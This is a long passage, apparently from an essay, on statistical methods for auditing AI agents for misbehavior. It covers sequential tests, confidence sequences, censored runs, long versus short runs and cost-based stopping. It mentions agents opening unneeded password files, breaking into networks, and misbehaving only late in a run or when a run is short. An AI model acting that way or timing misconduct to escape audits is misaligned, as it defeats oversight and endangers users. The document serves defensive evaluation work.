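Wald also found a way to estimate how many runs such a test takes. His method uses the logarithm of E, because the logarithms of the factors add up. For an agent with a 5% rate, log E rises by 0.0413 per run on average. If the test always ended exactly on a threshold, and on the correct one 95% of the time, log E would average 2.70 at the end. Dividing 2.70 by 0.0413 gives about 65 runs. For an agent with a 1% rate, log E falls by 0.0247 per run on average, and the same calculation gives about 109 runs.

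These estimates are too low, because E often jumps well past 20. Two bad runs at the very start take it to 25, for example. An exact calculation gives these figures:

| | Fixed test | Testing after every run |
|---|---|---|
| Average runs, agent with a 5% rate | 181 | 80 |
| Average runs, agent with a 1% rate | 181 | 114 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Chance of a false clearance | 4.9% | 4.8% |

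The sequential test is shorter on average for both agents and makes slightly fewer errors of each kind. The comparison overstates its advantage a little, because an auditor using the fixed test can stop at the fifth bad run. With the 5% agent that takes about 100 runs, so the sequential test saves closer to 20 runs than to 100. Most of the benefit comes from clearing good agents early, which the fixed test hardly allows. An agent with a 1% rate of bad runs has a 48% chance of being cleared at run 73, 24% at run 113 and 12% at run 153.

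Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with both error rates at least as low needs fewer runs on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in many cases it needs on average at least 50% fewer runs than a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates.

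The theorem compares tests by their actual error rates, and the test above has a false-alarm rate of 2.8% when the auditor would accept 5%. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, look for ways to use that slack. Many software packages use Wald's approximate thresholds, here 19 and 1/19, which guarantee only that the two error rates add up to at most 10%, so one could be slightly above 5%.

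Fischer and Ramdas propose a safer method, which caps the evidence at 20 because an auditor who stops there has no use for more. The cap lowers the average factor below 1, so they raise the factors until the average is 1 again. The improved test never stops later than the original. In their simulations with normally distributed data, it needed 3.4% to 11.8% fewer observations than a one-sided version of Wald's test. An audit might gain as well, because each bad run multiplies the evidence by 5 and can carry it past 20. In a problem as simple as the running example, however, the auditor can calculate the best thresholds directly, which Fischer and Ramdas recommend where possible.

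### A floor under the number of runs

Testing after every run removes wasted runs, but some distinctions take a lot of evidence however an auditor collects it. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower bound for tests that stop only to raise an alarm and are certain to catch a concerning agent eventually. If the runs are independent, the average number needed to catch it is at least

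log(1/α) / KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount that one run adds to log E when the agent is concerning. For a 5% rate against 1% it is the 0.0413 from before, so the bound is 73 runs. (Wald's estimate of 65 is lower because his test also stops when it wrongly clears an agent.)

The bound rises steeply as the two rates get closer:

| Rate to be told apart from 1% | Minimum average number of runs |
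|---|---|
| 5% | 73 |
| 3% | 228 |
| 2% | 765 |
| 1.5% | 2,737 |

From the second row on, the difference halves with each row and the number of runs more than triples. For small differences the factor approaches four, because the required number of runs grows as the inverse square of the difference. An auditor who wants to strictly enforce a 1% limit and catch agents at 1.5% needs thousands of runs under any stopping rule.

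An evaluator needs slightly more runs when the true rate is unknown and could lie anywhere above the tolerated limit. Agrawal and colleagues show that for rates very close to the limit, the number of runs must grow a little faster than the inverse square of the gap between the rate and the limit. The extra factor is the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows so slowly that it rarely matters in practice.

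### When the concerning rate is unknown

In a real audit, policy may set the highest misbehavior rate auditors will tolerate, but nobody knows beforehand whether an unacceptable agent will misbehave in 3% of its runs or in 30%.

The test against 1% remains valid in that case, but it is slower. It still flags agents with a true rate at or below 1% no more than 5% of the time, because the gambler's bets against them break even or lose on average. A gambler who bets on a 5% rate makes money in the long run only if the true rate is above about 2.5%. If the true rate is 3%, that gambler needs roughly 360 runs to reach 20, compared with about 228 for one who bets on 3%.

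One solution is for the gambler to put 50 cents on a strategy designed for a 5% rate and 50 cents on one designed for 20%. A bad run multiplies the first half by 5 and the second by 20, so if the first run is bad, total wealth becomes (5 + 20)/2 = 12.5, and if the next one is bad too, it passes 200. The average of two e-processes is an e-process, so 20 is still the right threshold. Splitting the money at most halves the gambler's wealth compared with putting everything on the better strategy, and if 5% of the agent's runs are bad, making up that half takes only about 17 additional runs.

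Statisticians call this the method of mixtures. The auditor can spread the initial dollar over any number of rates, or over a continuous range, as long as the shares are fixed before the runs begin.

Another solution is for the auditor to estimate the agent's rate of bad runs from the earlier runs before each new one, and bet accordingly. Ramdas and colleagues warn against using the raw estimate, because after ten clean runs it would be zero. An auditor who relied on it would bet everything on the next run being clean and lose it all at the first bad run. Their wealth would then stay at zero, however much the agent misbehaved afterwards. Auditors can prevent this by smoothing the estimate, for example by starting the count as if they had already seen one bad run in 20.

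The same approach works for grades of misbehavior. Let Xᵢ be a severity score between 0 and 1 for run i, and suppose the auditor tolerates an average severity of 0.01. The evidence is then

Kₙ = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − 0.01)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Xₙ − 0.01))

where λᵢ is the size of the bet on run i, which must be between 0 and 100 and may depend only on earlier runs. If every score is 0 or 1 and every λ is 4.04, this is the likelihood ratio from the running example. A larger λ reacts faster to bad runs but loses more on clean ones.

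### Intervals that hold at every run

A verdict shows only which side of a threshold the agent fell on, and most readers will also want a range of plausible rates. An ordinary 95% confidence interval can't supply one here because, like an ordinary test, it is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that all contain the true rate at once with a probability of at least 95%. To build one, imagine a separate gambler betting against every possible rate θ, and discard a rate as soon as the gambler betting against it reaches 20. Ramdas and colleagues describe a version that needs only a starting distribution over the rates. If that distribution treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the interval after n runs with k bad ones consists of every θ for which

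(n + 1) × C(n, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k) > 0.05

Apart from the n + 1, the left side is the probability of exactly k bad runs in n. Some examples:

| Runs | Bad runs | 95% confidence sequence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1.8% to 78% |
| 73 | 0 | 0% to 9.5% |
| 181 | 2 | 0.01% to 6.7% |
| 181 | 9 | 1.2% to 12.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.2% to 2.8% |

These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. For nine bad runs in 181, an ordinary 95% interval goes from about 2.3% to 9.2%, and this one is about 1.7 times as wide. That ratio is typical, since Ramdas and colleagues give a range of 1.5 to 2.

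The second row differs from the earlier test, which ruled out a 5% rate and cleared an agent after 73 clean runs. The interval still includes 5% at that point and excludes it only after 158 clean runs, because the gamblers behind the interval spread their money over all rates up to 100%, most of which are irrelevant for an agent that never misbehaves. A starting distribution that favors low rates, with an average of 5%, reduces the 158 runs to 93. The auditor has to choose this distribution in advance, but a poor choice can only widen the intervals, not break the 95% guarantee.

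### What the guarantee leaves out

An anytime-valid test does not come with a date. Suppose the auditor stops at run 181 whatever happens, and reports an unresolved verdict if E is still between the thresholds:

| After at most 181 runs | Agent with a 1% rate | Agent with a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 83.8% | 4.1% |
| Condemned | 2.6% | 87.9% |
| Unresolved | 13.6% | 8.0% |

Both errors remain under 5%, but the sequential test would flag the 5% agent only 88% of the time, compared with 95% for the fixed test. Ramdas and colleagues acknowledge this loss of power (the chance of catching an agent that really is concerning). At any given number of runs, the best fixed test has more power. The sequential test compensates by finishing early most of the time, but that is little use to an auditor who has already paid for 181 runs and has a fixed deadline.

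The delay is worst for agents between the two rates. At a 2.5% rate, log E has almost no tendency to rise or fall. Such an agent takes 162 runs on average, and one audit in three goes past 181. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics warns that the average can exceed the length of the fixed test when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses, though it doesn't in this example. The statistician Gary Lorden's remedy is to choose a middle rate, such as 2.5%, and run two tests side by side. The auditor raises the alarm if one test gives enough evidence that the rate is 2.5% rather than 1%, and clears the agent if the other gives enough evidence that it is 2.5% rather than 5%. With a well-chosen middle rate and small error limits, this nearly minimizes the worst-case average length.

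Using fewer runs doesn't always save time either. If the runs take so long that the auditor has to start them all together, most of the money is spent by the time the first results arrive. Auditors can compromise by starting runs in batches of, say, 20 and checking E after each batch. The error limits still hold, and the extra runs amount to at most part of a batch.

When an alarm comes early, the observed rate of bad runs is still too high. Two bad runs in seven is a rate of 29%, but the agent's true rate may well be 5%. The confidence sequence's range of 1.8% to 78% better reflects the uncertainty after seven runs.

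The method also doesn't prevent an auditor from trying several bets on the same data and reporting the most profitable one. Ramdas and colleagues call this e-hacking, and point out that a bet counts only if the gambler made it before seeing the outcome. So sequential tests need preregistration too. The auditor has to commit in advance to the bets and to a definition of a bad run, but not to a number of runs.

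The guarantee also applies only to the conditions the auditor sampled. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, which uses likelihood ratios on pass-or-fail scores, stresses that finding a failure proves a system isn't robust, but passing a targeted set of tests doesn't prove that it is. The paper shows that a pass can support the broader conclusion only if the auditor's search would eventually find a failure if one exists. No choice of bets can meet that condition if every run ends before the bad behavior would begin. The auditor will clear such an agent after 73 clean runs, and another 7,300 would make the evidence look stronger without testing for the later behavior.

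## The case for runs as long as the agent's real work

If customers will leave an agent to work for a month, one-hour runs never reach the conditions of the later weeks. By then, the agent is relying on its old notes, working in files it has already changed, and attempting whatever was too hard to finish at the start. This is the argument for prioritizing the length of each run over the number of runs.

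### A year to learn what a year does

In the June 2026 essay *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, later a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown objects to giving a model a single score per test. Brown wants evaluators to plot performance against test-time compute, which is the computing a model does while it works on a task rather than during training. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, dollars or hours. Brown also wants companies to update their safety policies to account for realistic heavy use.

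In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a podcast interview about the essay, Brown said this used to matter less because GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could do little more with $10 million than with $10. Evaluators could run a model until it stopped improving. Recent models can keep improving for weeks on some tests with suitable software around them, yet most companies' safety policies set no budget for tests of dangerous abilities.

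The interview also covered Brown's argument that only a month-long run fully shows what a model can do in a month. The host, Sarah Guo, recalled that the essay extends this to a year and pointed out that it applies to harmful tasks as well as useful ones. A developer who wants to know whether an agent becomes misaligned over a year of work may therefore have to watch it for a year.

Tests this long conflict with the way companies release models. OpenAI was releasing a new model every two or three months, according to Brown, so by the end of a year-long test, the model would already have four to six successors. Even if an auditor started 181 month-long runs on the same day, the test would still take a third to a half of the time between releases. A simulated office can skip the nights and the waiting for replies, but the model's own computation still takes time, and extra hardware doesn't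 help much when each step depends on the one before. Brown concedes that developers could delay their releases to finish testing, but says competition gives them a strong reason not to.

Brown cites the Erdős unit distance conjecture as evidence that short tests miss some of what a model can do. An internal OpenAI model disproved this geometry conjecture in 2026. Other people then got the disproof from GPT-5.5, which was already public, by having it list possible strategies and explore the promising ones. Brown guesses that an automated version of this search would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000, but nobody had tried it. The people steering GPT-5.5 already knew that a disproof existed, which weakens the example.

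Longer runs don't help with every task. A person who doesn't know when Abraham Lincoln was born won't work it out by thinking for a week, Brown notes, and neither will a model. But anyone who keeps trying numbers will eventually solve a sudoku. Most tasks fall between these two, and evaluators have to find out by experiment how much a longer run helps.

### What larger budgets revealed

Evaluators once had a good reason to keep runs short. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that most of the models it tested stopped improving long before they reached their token limits.

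The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this had changed for hacking tasks. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and the security company Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular 1,000 turns. Because a model can take in only limited text at once, software condensed earlier parts of the run as it went on. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

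The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that pace, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per run.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026) tested whether this holds outside hacking. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same software and instructions on five benchmarks. Each task had five runs in which the model learned whether each answer it submitted was correct, and five in which it didn't. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. The table compares the budgets that published evaluations typically use with the larger ones in this experiment.

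| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
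| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a much larger gain on software tasks, about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both figures are correct, because most of that 25% comes before the point where the more generous published tests stop. An evaluator who stops software runs at 1 million tokens therefore misses a lot, while one who already allows 10 million probably misses little. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

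Larger budgets can also be wasted. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, describes one model that did almost no better on a set of hacking tasks when given a substantially larger token budget. The model may have been using its tokens without making progress.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. At the full budget, the ten short runs did better on all five benchmarks. The advantage was large on Humanity's Last Exam, where they solved 61% of questions and the long run solved 42%, but only three to six points on the software and mathematics tasks. On those tasks, one long run did better until the total budget was close to the maximum. Even at the maximum, three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath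 with ten short runs.

Long runs are better for work in which each step builds on earlier ones, which is most of what agents do. If a task takes about 10 million tokens and almost never succeeds before 5 million, ten runs of 1 million tokens will almost certainly all fail. The case for long runs is much weaker for questions that a model can answer from scratch on each attempt.

The necessary length of a run also depends on the size of the task. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with the time the task would take a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates an attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

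Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute because a task is larger from using more compute on a task of the same size. The distinction matters when choosing a compute budget. An agent with a larger job needs a longer run to finish, whereas an agent that keeps retrying the same small job usually gains less from each further attempt.

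### A run that hits its limit has not failed

If an agent reaches a limit of 1 million tokens before finishing its task, evaluators usually record a failure. But they have observed only that the agent needs more than a million tokens, if it can do the task at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The classic case is a medical study that ends while some patients are still alive. The researchers don't know how long these patients will live, but they would badly underestimate survival if they recorded them as having died on the last day.

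Leaving out censored runs is wrong too, because quick successes are overrepresented among the runs that remain. Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times and succeeds twice within 1 million tokens. The evaluator then runs short of money, so four of the other eight runs stop at 1 million tokens and four continue to 10 million, where two more succeed. Counting every unfinished run as a failure gives a success rate of 40%, while leaving out the four that stopped early gives 67%.

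The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival data, avoids both errors by working in stages. At 1 million tokens, 80% of the runs were still unsolved. Half of those that continued were solved by 10 million tokens, so an estimated 40% would remain unsolved at that point, for a success rate of 60%. The estimate assumes that the evaluator's choice of which runs to stop did not depend on how the runs were going. If the evaluator had stopped the four that looked hopeless, 60% would be too high.

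Evaluators have to record why each run ended. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) points out that an agent may stop before it has used up its budget, so a larger budget doesn't automatically produce a longer run. The paper suggests reporting the share of the budget used. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by METR researchers, joelbkr describes a benchmark that allows agents ten hours to train a language model. Several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score better. A short run that the agent ends by itself is still complete, but it is the wrong run to observe if the agent's real users will tell it to continue.

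In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the software ended a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. This rule ended at least 92% of the unsolved runs on three of the five benchmarks. On TerminalBench, 39% of the unsolved runs with feedback ran out of tokens, so a good part of the apparent failure there came from cutting runs off before their outcome was known.

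Censoring greatly lowers estimates of how long a task an agent can handle, because a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated rate of progress over the past year was also about 60% higher at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

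The same reasoning applies to misbehavior. If an auditor stops a clean run at step 100, the run shows only that the first bad act, if there is one, comes after step 100. Recording the run as "benign" treats a censored observation as a complete one, and this time the mistake makes the agent look better than the evidence supports.

### Predicting long runs from short ones

As a partial remedy, Brown suggests that evaluators might test up to a budget they can afford and extrapolate from there, if performance rises smoothly with the budget. AISI's curves did rise smoothly, though they were still climbing at 100 million tokens. Brown added that there had been little research on how to make such extrapolations.

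In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (ICML 2026), Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at individual tasks instead of the overall success rate. They found that the successful runs at any one task need similar numbers of tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success at a task is therefore close to zero up to a certain budget, then rises quickly and levels off. The overall curve can still look straight on that scale. For example, if one task becomes solvable at around 1 million tokens, another at 2 million and a third at 4 million, each doubling of the budget adds one solvable task.

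Their full evaluation required five runs of each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens in total. They then tried only 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, and fitted a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions. These runs used less than a thousandth of the full token budget and were enough to tell successive generations of models apart.

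That is an impressive saving, but forecasting what a new model will do with 50 million tokens is harder than recognizing that it is better than the last one. Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve. At 1 million tokens, a task that the agent would solve at 20 million can look exactly like one it will never solve. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep doing longer runs. AISI, where some of the same researchers work, still lists forecasting from shorter runs as an open question.

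*EdgeBench* (2026) ran each model three times on each of 134 tasks, for 12 hours per run. Averaged over many tasks, progress followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time, but the curves for single tasks varied widely. An evaluator can therefore forecast average progress much better than progress on a particular task, which is often what a safety auditor cares about.

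The averages can mislead too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rated the solutions of four agent systems on the Elo scale used in chess. All four kept improving with larger token budgets, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then declined. A straight line drawn through the steepest part would therefore overestimate later performance. joelbkr recalls that METR's researchers made the opposite mistake. They were sure that performance on a set of machine-learning tasks would soon level off as they added more attempts, but it never did.

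An agent may also work differently when it expects a short run. In a note on measuring a model's ability, METR (2026) observes that someone with a week to spend on a problem will choose a different strategy from someone with a day. So the first day of a week-long run isn't equivalent to a one-day run, and evaluators can't combine the two in one curve. According to METR, nobody knows how large this effect is in practice. Evaluators who want to extrapolate should at least give the agent the budget it would have in real use and cut the run off without warning.

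### From ability to conduct

These experiments measured what agents can do, so they are evidence of how agents tend to behave only if longer runs contain more opportunities for bad behavior.

Suppose an agent misuses 1% of the opportunities it gets, for example by opening a file of passwords that it doesn't need. If it comes across one such file per run, 1% of its runs will be bad, which the auditor tolerates. If it comes across one every day, 26% of its month-long runs will be bad. But if the only file is in the folder where every run begins, a month-long run reveals no more than a ten-minute one. Auditors could check which case applies by counting the opportunities in a few runs of different lengths, which takes much less testing than waiting for the misbehavior.

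The token experiments are relevant to some kinds of misbehavior because the bad act is a difficult task. An agent that needs 30 million tokens to break into a network can't do so in a run of 1 million, even if it is inclined to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gave an internal model more opportunities for unwanted actions, and that the company's usual tests before deployment had missed some of the resulting behavior. OpenAI concludes that tests should match the length of real use, but the post describes incidents and doesn't compare the same model's bad-run rate at different lengths.

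Even without an experiment, the auditor knows that continuing a run can turn it from clean to bad but never from bad to clean. If 5% of runs are bad by step 100, at least 5% will be bad by step 2,000. The auditor can therefore condemn an agent based on short runs, unless it misbehaved because it knew its time was short. Clearing the agent for longer work requires a further assumption about how it would behave after the short runs end.

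The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, under which only the total number of steps matters. To rule out a 5% bad-run rate in 2,000-step runs with 95% confidence, the auditor needs either 59 clean runs of 2,000 steps or 1,169 clean runs of 100 steps, which is just under 120,000 steps either way. Even if the usual 181 short runs were all clean, up to 28% of the 2,000-step runs could still be bad.

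An auditor can make up for short runs by doing more of them if the hazard is constant, but not if it rises late in a run. Long runs still need to be repeated, however. To rule out a 5% rate of misbehavior in month-long work without assuming anything about the hazard, an auditor needs at least 59 month-long runs with no misbehavior.

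## The case for letting costs and prior beliefs set the length

Few auditors can afford 59 month-long runs, and it isn't obvious that they should want to do that many. According to decision theory, another run is worth doing only if the expected improvement in the final decision is worth more than the run costs. That depends on the cost of a run, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and what the auditor already believes about the agent.

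In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) described the general problem of choosing, at each stage, whether to act or pay for more information, when a wrong action causes a loss. They solved it explicitly for two possible actions and a fixed cost per observation. That case fits an auditor who must either clear an agent or condemn it.

Suppose that one in ten agents of this type misbehaves in 5% of runs and the other nine misbehave in 1%. Before the first run, the odds that the agent is the 5% kind are 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio from the sequential test. After 40 clean runs, that ratio is 0.19 and the odds are 0.021, so the probability that the agent is the 5% kind has fallen from 10% to about 2%. If run 41 is bad, the probability rises to 9.6%.

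### Why the reason for stopping drops out

The probability is 2% whether the auditor planned 40 runs from the start, ran out of money, or stopped because they liked the results. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, call this the stopping rule principle, which holds that the reason for ending an experiment should not affect the conclusions anyone draws from its data.

Suppose an auditor sees two bad runs in seven, the second on the last run, and p is the probability that any one run is bad. If the auditor had planned seven runs, the probability of two bad ones is 21p²(1 − p)⁵. If the auditor had planned to stop at the second bad run, the probability of stopping at run seven is 6p²(1 − p)⁵. The 21 and the 6 cancel when the auditor compares p = 5% with p = 1%, so under either plan the result is about 20 times as likely at 5% as at 1%.

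Berger and Wolpert illustrate the alternative with a scientist who brings a statistician 100 observations that are just significant at the 5% level. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant. The scientist would have collected another 100, so the threshold has to be stricter and the result is no longer significant. The scientist then collects another 100, and the new result passes the stricter threshold. But if it had not passed, the scientist would have collected more data, provided a grant was renewed, so the statistician can't give a verdict until the funder decides, even though that decision doesn't change the data.

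In the early 1960s, the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage applied the principle even to someone who stops only when the data meet a condition that they are sure to meet eventually. The blog post *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) quotes the passage. Armitage, who later calculated how repeated testing raises the error rate, found this hard to accept. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the record of a discussion that included Savage, Armitage agrees that the probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule. Savage and others counted that in favor of Bayesian methods, but Armitage said, "My own feeling goes the other way." *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) defends a similar position, that researchers may test repeatedly but the error rate they report has to include the chance of a significant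 result at any of the points where they could have stopped.

### When the prior is wrong or merely convenient

The two camps are calculating different things. Suppose the auditor clears the agent once the probability that it is the 5% kind drops below 5%, and condemns it once that probability rises above 95%. Nineteen clean runs in a row are enough to clear it. Just under 5% of the agents that pass will be the 5% kind, as intended, but an agent of that kind has about a 46% chance of passing. The cleared agents are mostly good because most agents were good to begin with. If half of all agents, instead of one in ten, were the 5% kind, they would make up 31% of those that pass.

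De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, tested what happens when the true effects don't follow the prior. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder had simulated experiments that ended when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations, and found that the odds were accurate despite early stopping. But Rouder had drawn the true effects from the prior used in the analysis. De Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the effect at one plausible value and used a popular default prior. With a fixed number of observations, the odds were somewhat off. When the simulated researcher could stop early, the odds greatly overstated how certain the researcher should be.

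Few people who use a default prior believe it literally. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes, gives an even chance that an agent misbehaves in more than half of its runs and only a 6% chance that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of them. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would take a small bet that the prior implies is favorable, and most said no.

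Convenient priors can badly mislead an auditor too. Suppose the auditor compares a 1% rate with an unknown rate, and treats every value of the unknown rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Eleven clean runs then give odds of more than 10 to 1 in favor of the 1% rate. But an agent with a 5% rate produces eleven clean runs 57% of the time, so the runs favor 1% over 5% by only 1.6 to 1. The first figure is so much higher because the prior gives most of its weight to high rates, such as 50%, that eleven clean runs make very unlikely.

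*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an AISI tool that ends an evaluation when the estimate is precise enough, without weighing costs or losses. Its default prior puts about 95% of the weight on success rates between 5% and 95%, which suits an auditor who wants to tell 1% from 5% poorly. On simulated data with a true rate of 0.65%, the basic rule stopped after 120 trials, with an estimate of 2.7%. With a safeguard for low rates, which by default requires an interval five times narrower, it stopped after 910 trials, with an estimate of 0.8%.

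The safeguard doesn't apply to high scores, so an auditor who uses the tool should record a bad run as 1 and a clean run as 0. If the scores are reversed, a 1% bad-run rate is recorded as a 99% success rate, and the safeguard doesn't apply. Pilditch also notes that one part of the calculation uses a prior set from the data, so the stopping rule principle doesn't strictly cover it.

A Bayesian auditor can still stop early. De Heide and Grünwald accept early stopping for someone who really believes the prior. They also show that the limit on false alarms still holds when the hypothesis under test is a single fixed rate, like the 1% here. The auditor can publish the likelihood ratio as well as the final probability, so that a reader with a different prior can calculate their own.

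### The price of one more run

Suppose a run costs $100, a false alarm costs $1 million in lost business, and a false clearance does $10 million of harm. The auditor still starts with a 10% probability that the agent is the 5% kind. If every run is clean, it is best to stop after 136 runs. The probability has then fallen to 0.04%, so clearing the agent carries an expected loss of about $4,070.

Getting one more clean run ahead would reduce that loss by 4%, or about $164. Each run costs $100, but even a good agent has a bad run one time in a hundred, and the auditor then needs 39 clean runs to get back to the same probability. Getting one clean run ahead therefore takes 1.67 runs on average and costs $167, slightly more than it saves.

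Each bad run adds 40 runs to the total needed for clearance. The auditor condemns the agent when the probability reaches about 99.6%. Judging a 1% agent takes about 227 runs on average, or $22,700, and the auditor clears a 5% agent only 0.4% of the time. This test is much stricter than one with 5% error limits because the $100 cost of a run is so small compared with the possible harm.

The price of a run changes the stopping point less than one might expect:

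| Price per run | Clean runs in a row before clearing |
|---|---|
| $10 | 192 |
| $100 | 136 |
| $1,000 | 80 |
| $10,000 | about 25 |

If the price of a run rises tenfold, the audit gets about 56 runs shorter. The same happens if the harm from a false clearance falls tenfold, so the auditor can work with rough guesses of both. The auditor can also start from a stopping point and work out how much harm would justify it. The earlier sequential test clears an agent after 73 clean runs. With a 10% prior, that is the right place to stop if a false clearance costs about as much as 7,500 runs, or $750,000 at $100 per run.

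The prior has a similar effect. At $100 per run, an auditor whose prior is 1% should stop after 78 clean runs, and one whose prior is 50% should stop after 189. If the developer's prior is 1% and its critics' prior is 50%, 189 clean runs should satisfy both.

Real evaluations have more than two possible rates, and some runs cost more than others. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) applies similar reasoning to picking the best of several language models, and its method often finds a nearly optimal one at low cost. The paper leaves to future work how to set the prior in a principled way and how to handle costs that vary between evaluations.

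### What runs cost and how long evaluators get

Computing is often the cheap part of an evaluation. In AISI's hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, the fixed test of 181 runs would cost about $1,810. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

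Costs rise when a company tests many tasks and repeats the test after every change. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each. At $5 to $15 per run, a single check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Those figures are illustrative, and the paper's actual experiments cost far less, at $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents each.

Human review costs more. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators therefore use software to pick out suspicious passages, but someone still has to check them. If that takes a specialist half an hour at $180 an hour, it adds $90 to AISI's $10, which would give the $100 price used above.

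Before a release, evaluators may run out of days before they run out of money. In the 2025 and 2026 cases described earlier, outside evaluators had between three working days and about four weeks. The table shows how far one reviewer would get in each period, checking 16 runs a day, if every run were clean:

| Time available | Runs checked | Probability of the 5% kind | Expected loss from clearing |
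|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working days | 48 | 1.5% | $151,000 |
| 1 week | 80 | 0.4% | $41,000 |
| 4 weeks | 136, then stop | 0.04% | $4,000 |

After three days, the expected loss is still large enough that the auditor should want to continue. More reviewers would help, but they can't make a long run finish sooner. The European Union's guideline of 20 business days would be enough in this example, though it is too short for even one month-long run.

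### Five hundred short runs or ten long ones

With 500 million tokens, an auditor can do 500 runs of 1 million tokens each, or 10 runs of 50 million. If all 500 short runs are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of short runs are bad. If all 10 long runs are clean, the auditor can say with the same confidence only that fewer than 26% of long runs are bad.

The short runs give a much lower limit, but it applies to runs of one million tokens, not fifty million. If the hazard is constant, each million-token stretch of a long run carries a risk of up to 0.6%, so the bad-run rate of long runs could be as high as 1 − (1 − 0.006)^50, or 26%. The ten long runs gave the same limit, because only the total number of tokens matters when the hazard is constant.

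If the hazard changes during a run, the split determines what the auditor can find. The table compares three agents and includes a mixed plan that uses half the tokens for 250 short runs and half for five long ones.

| Agent's behavior | Chance that 500 short runs catch it | Chance that 10 long runs catch it | Chance that the mixed plan catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at a constant 0.6% per million tokens | 95% | 95% | 95% |
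| Misbehaves in 2% of runs, always in the first million tokens | over 99% | 18% | 99% |
| Misbehaves in 30% of long runs, never before 20 million tokens | 0% | 97% | 83% |

An auditor who considers the three patterns equally likely has a 65% chance of catching the agent with short runs alone, 70% with long runs alone and 93% with a mixture. The mixture is the best choice here because the auditor doesn't know which pattern to expect. Strong evidence that bad behavior comes early would favor short runs.

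Short runs can also cover 500 different tasks, while ten long runs can cover only ten. If the agent misbehaves on one kind of task in fifty, an auditor who uses ten long runs will probably never assign that kind.

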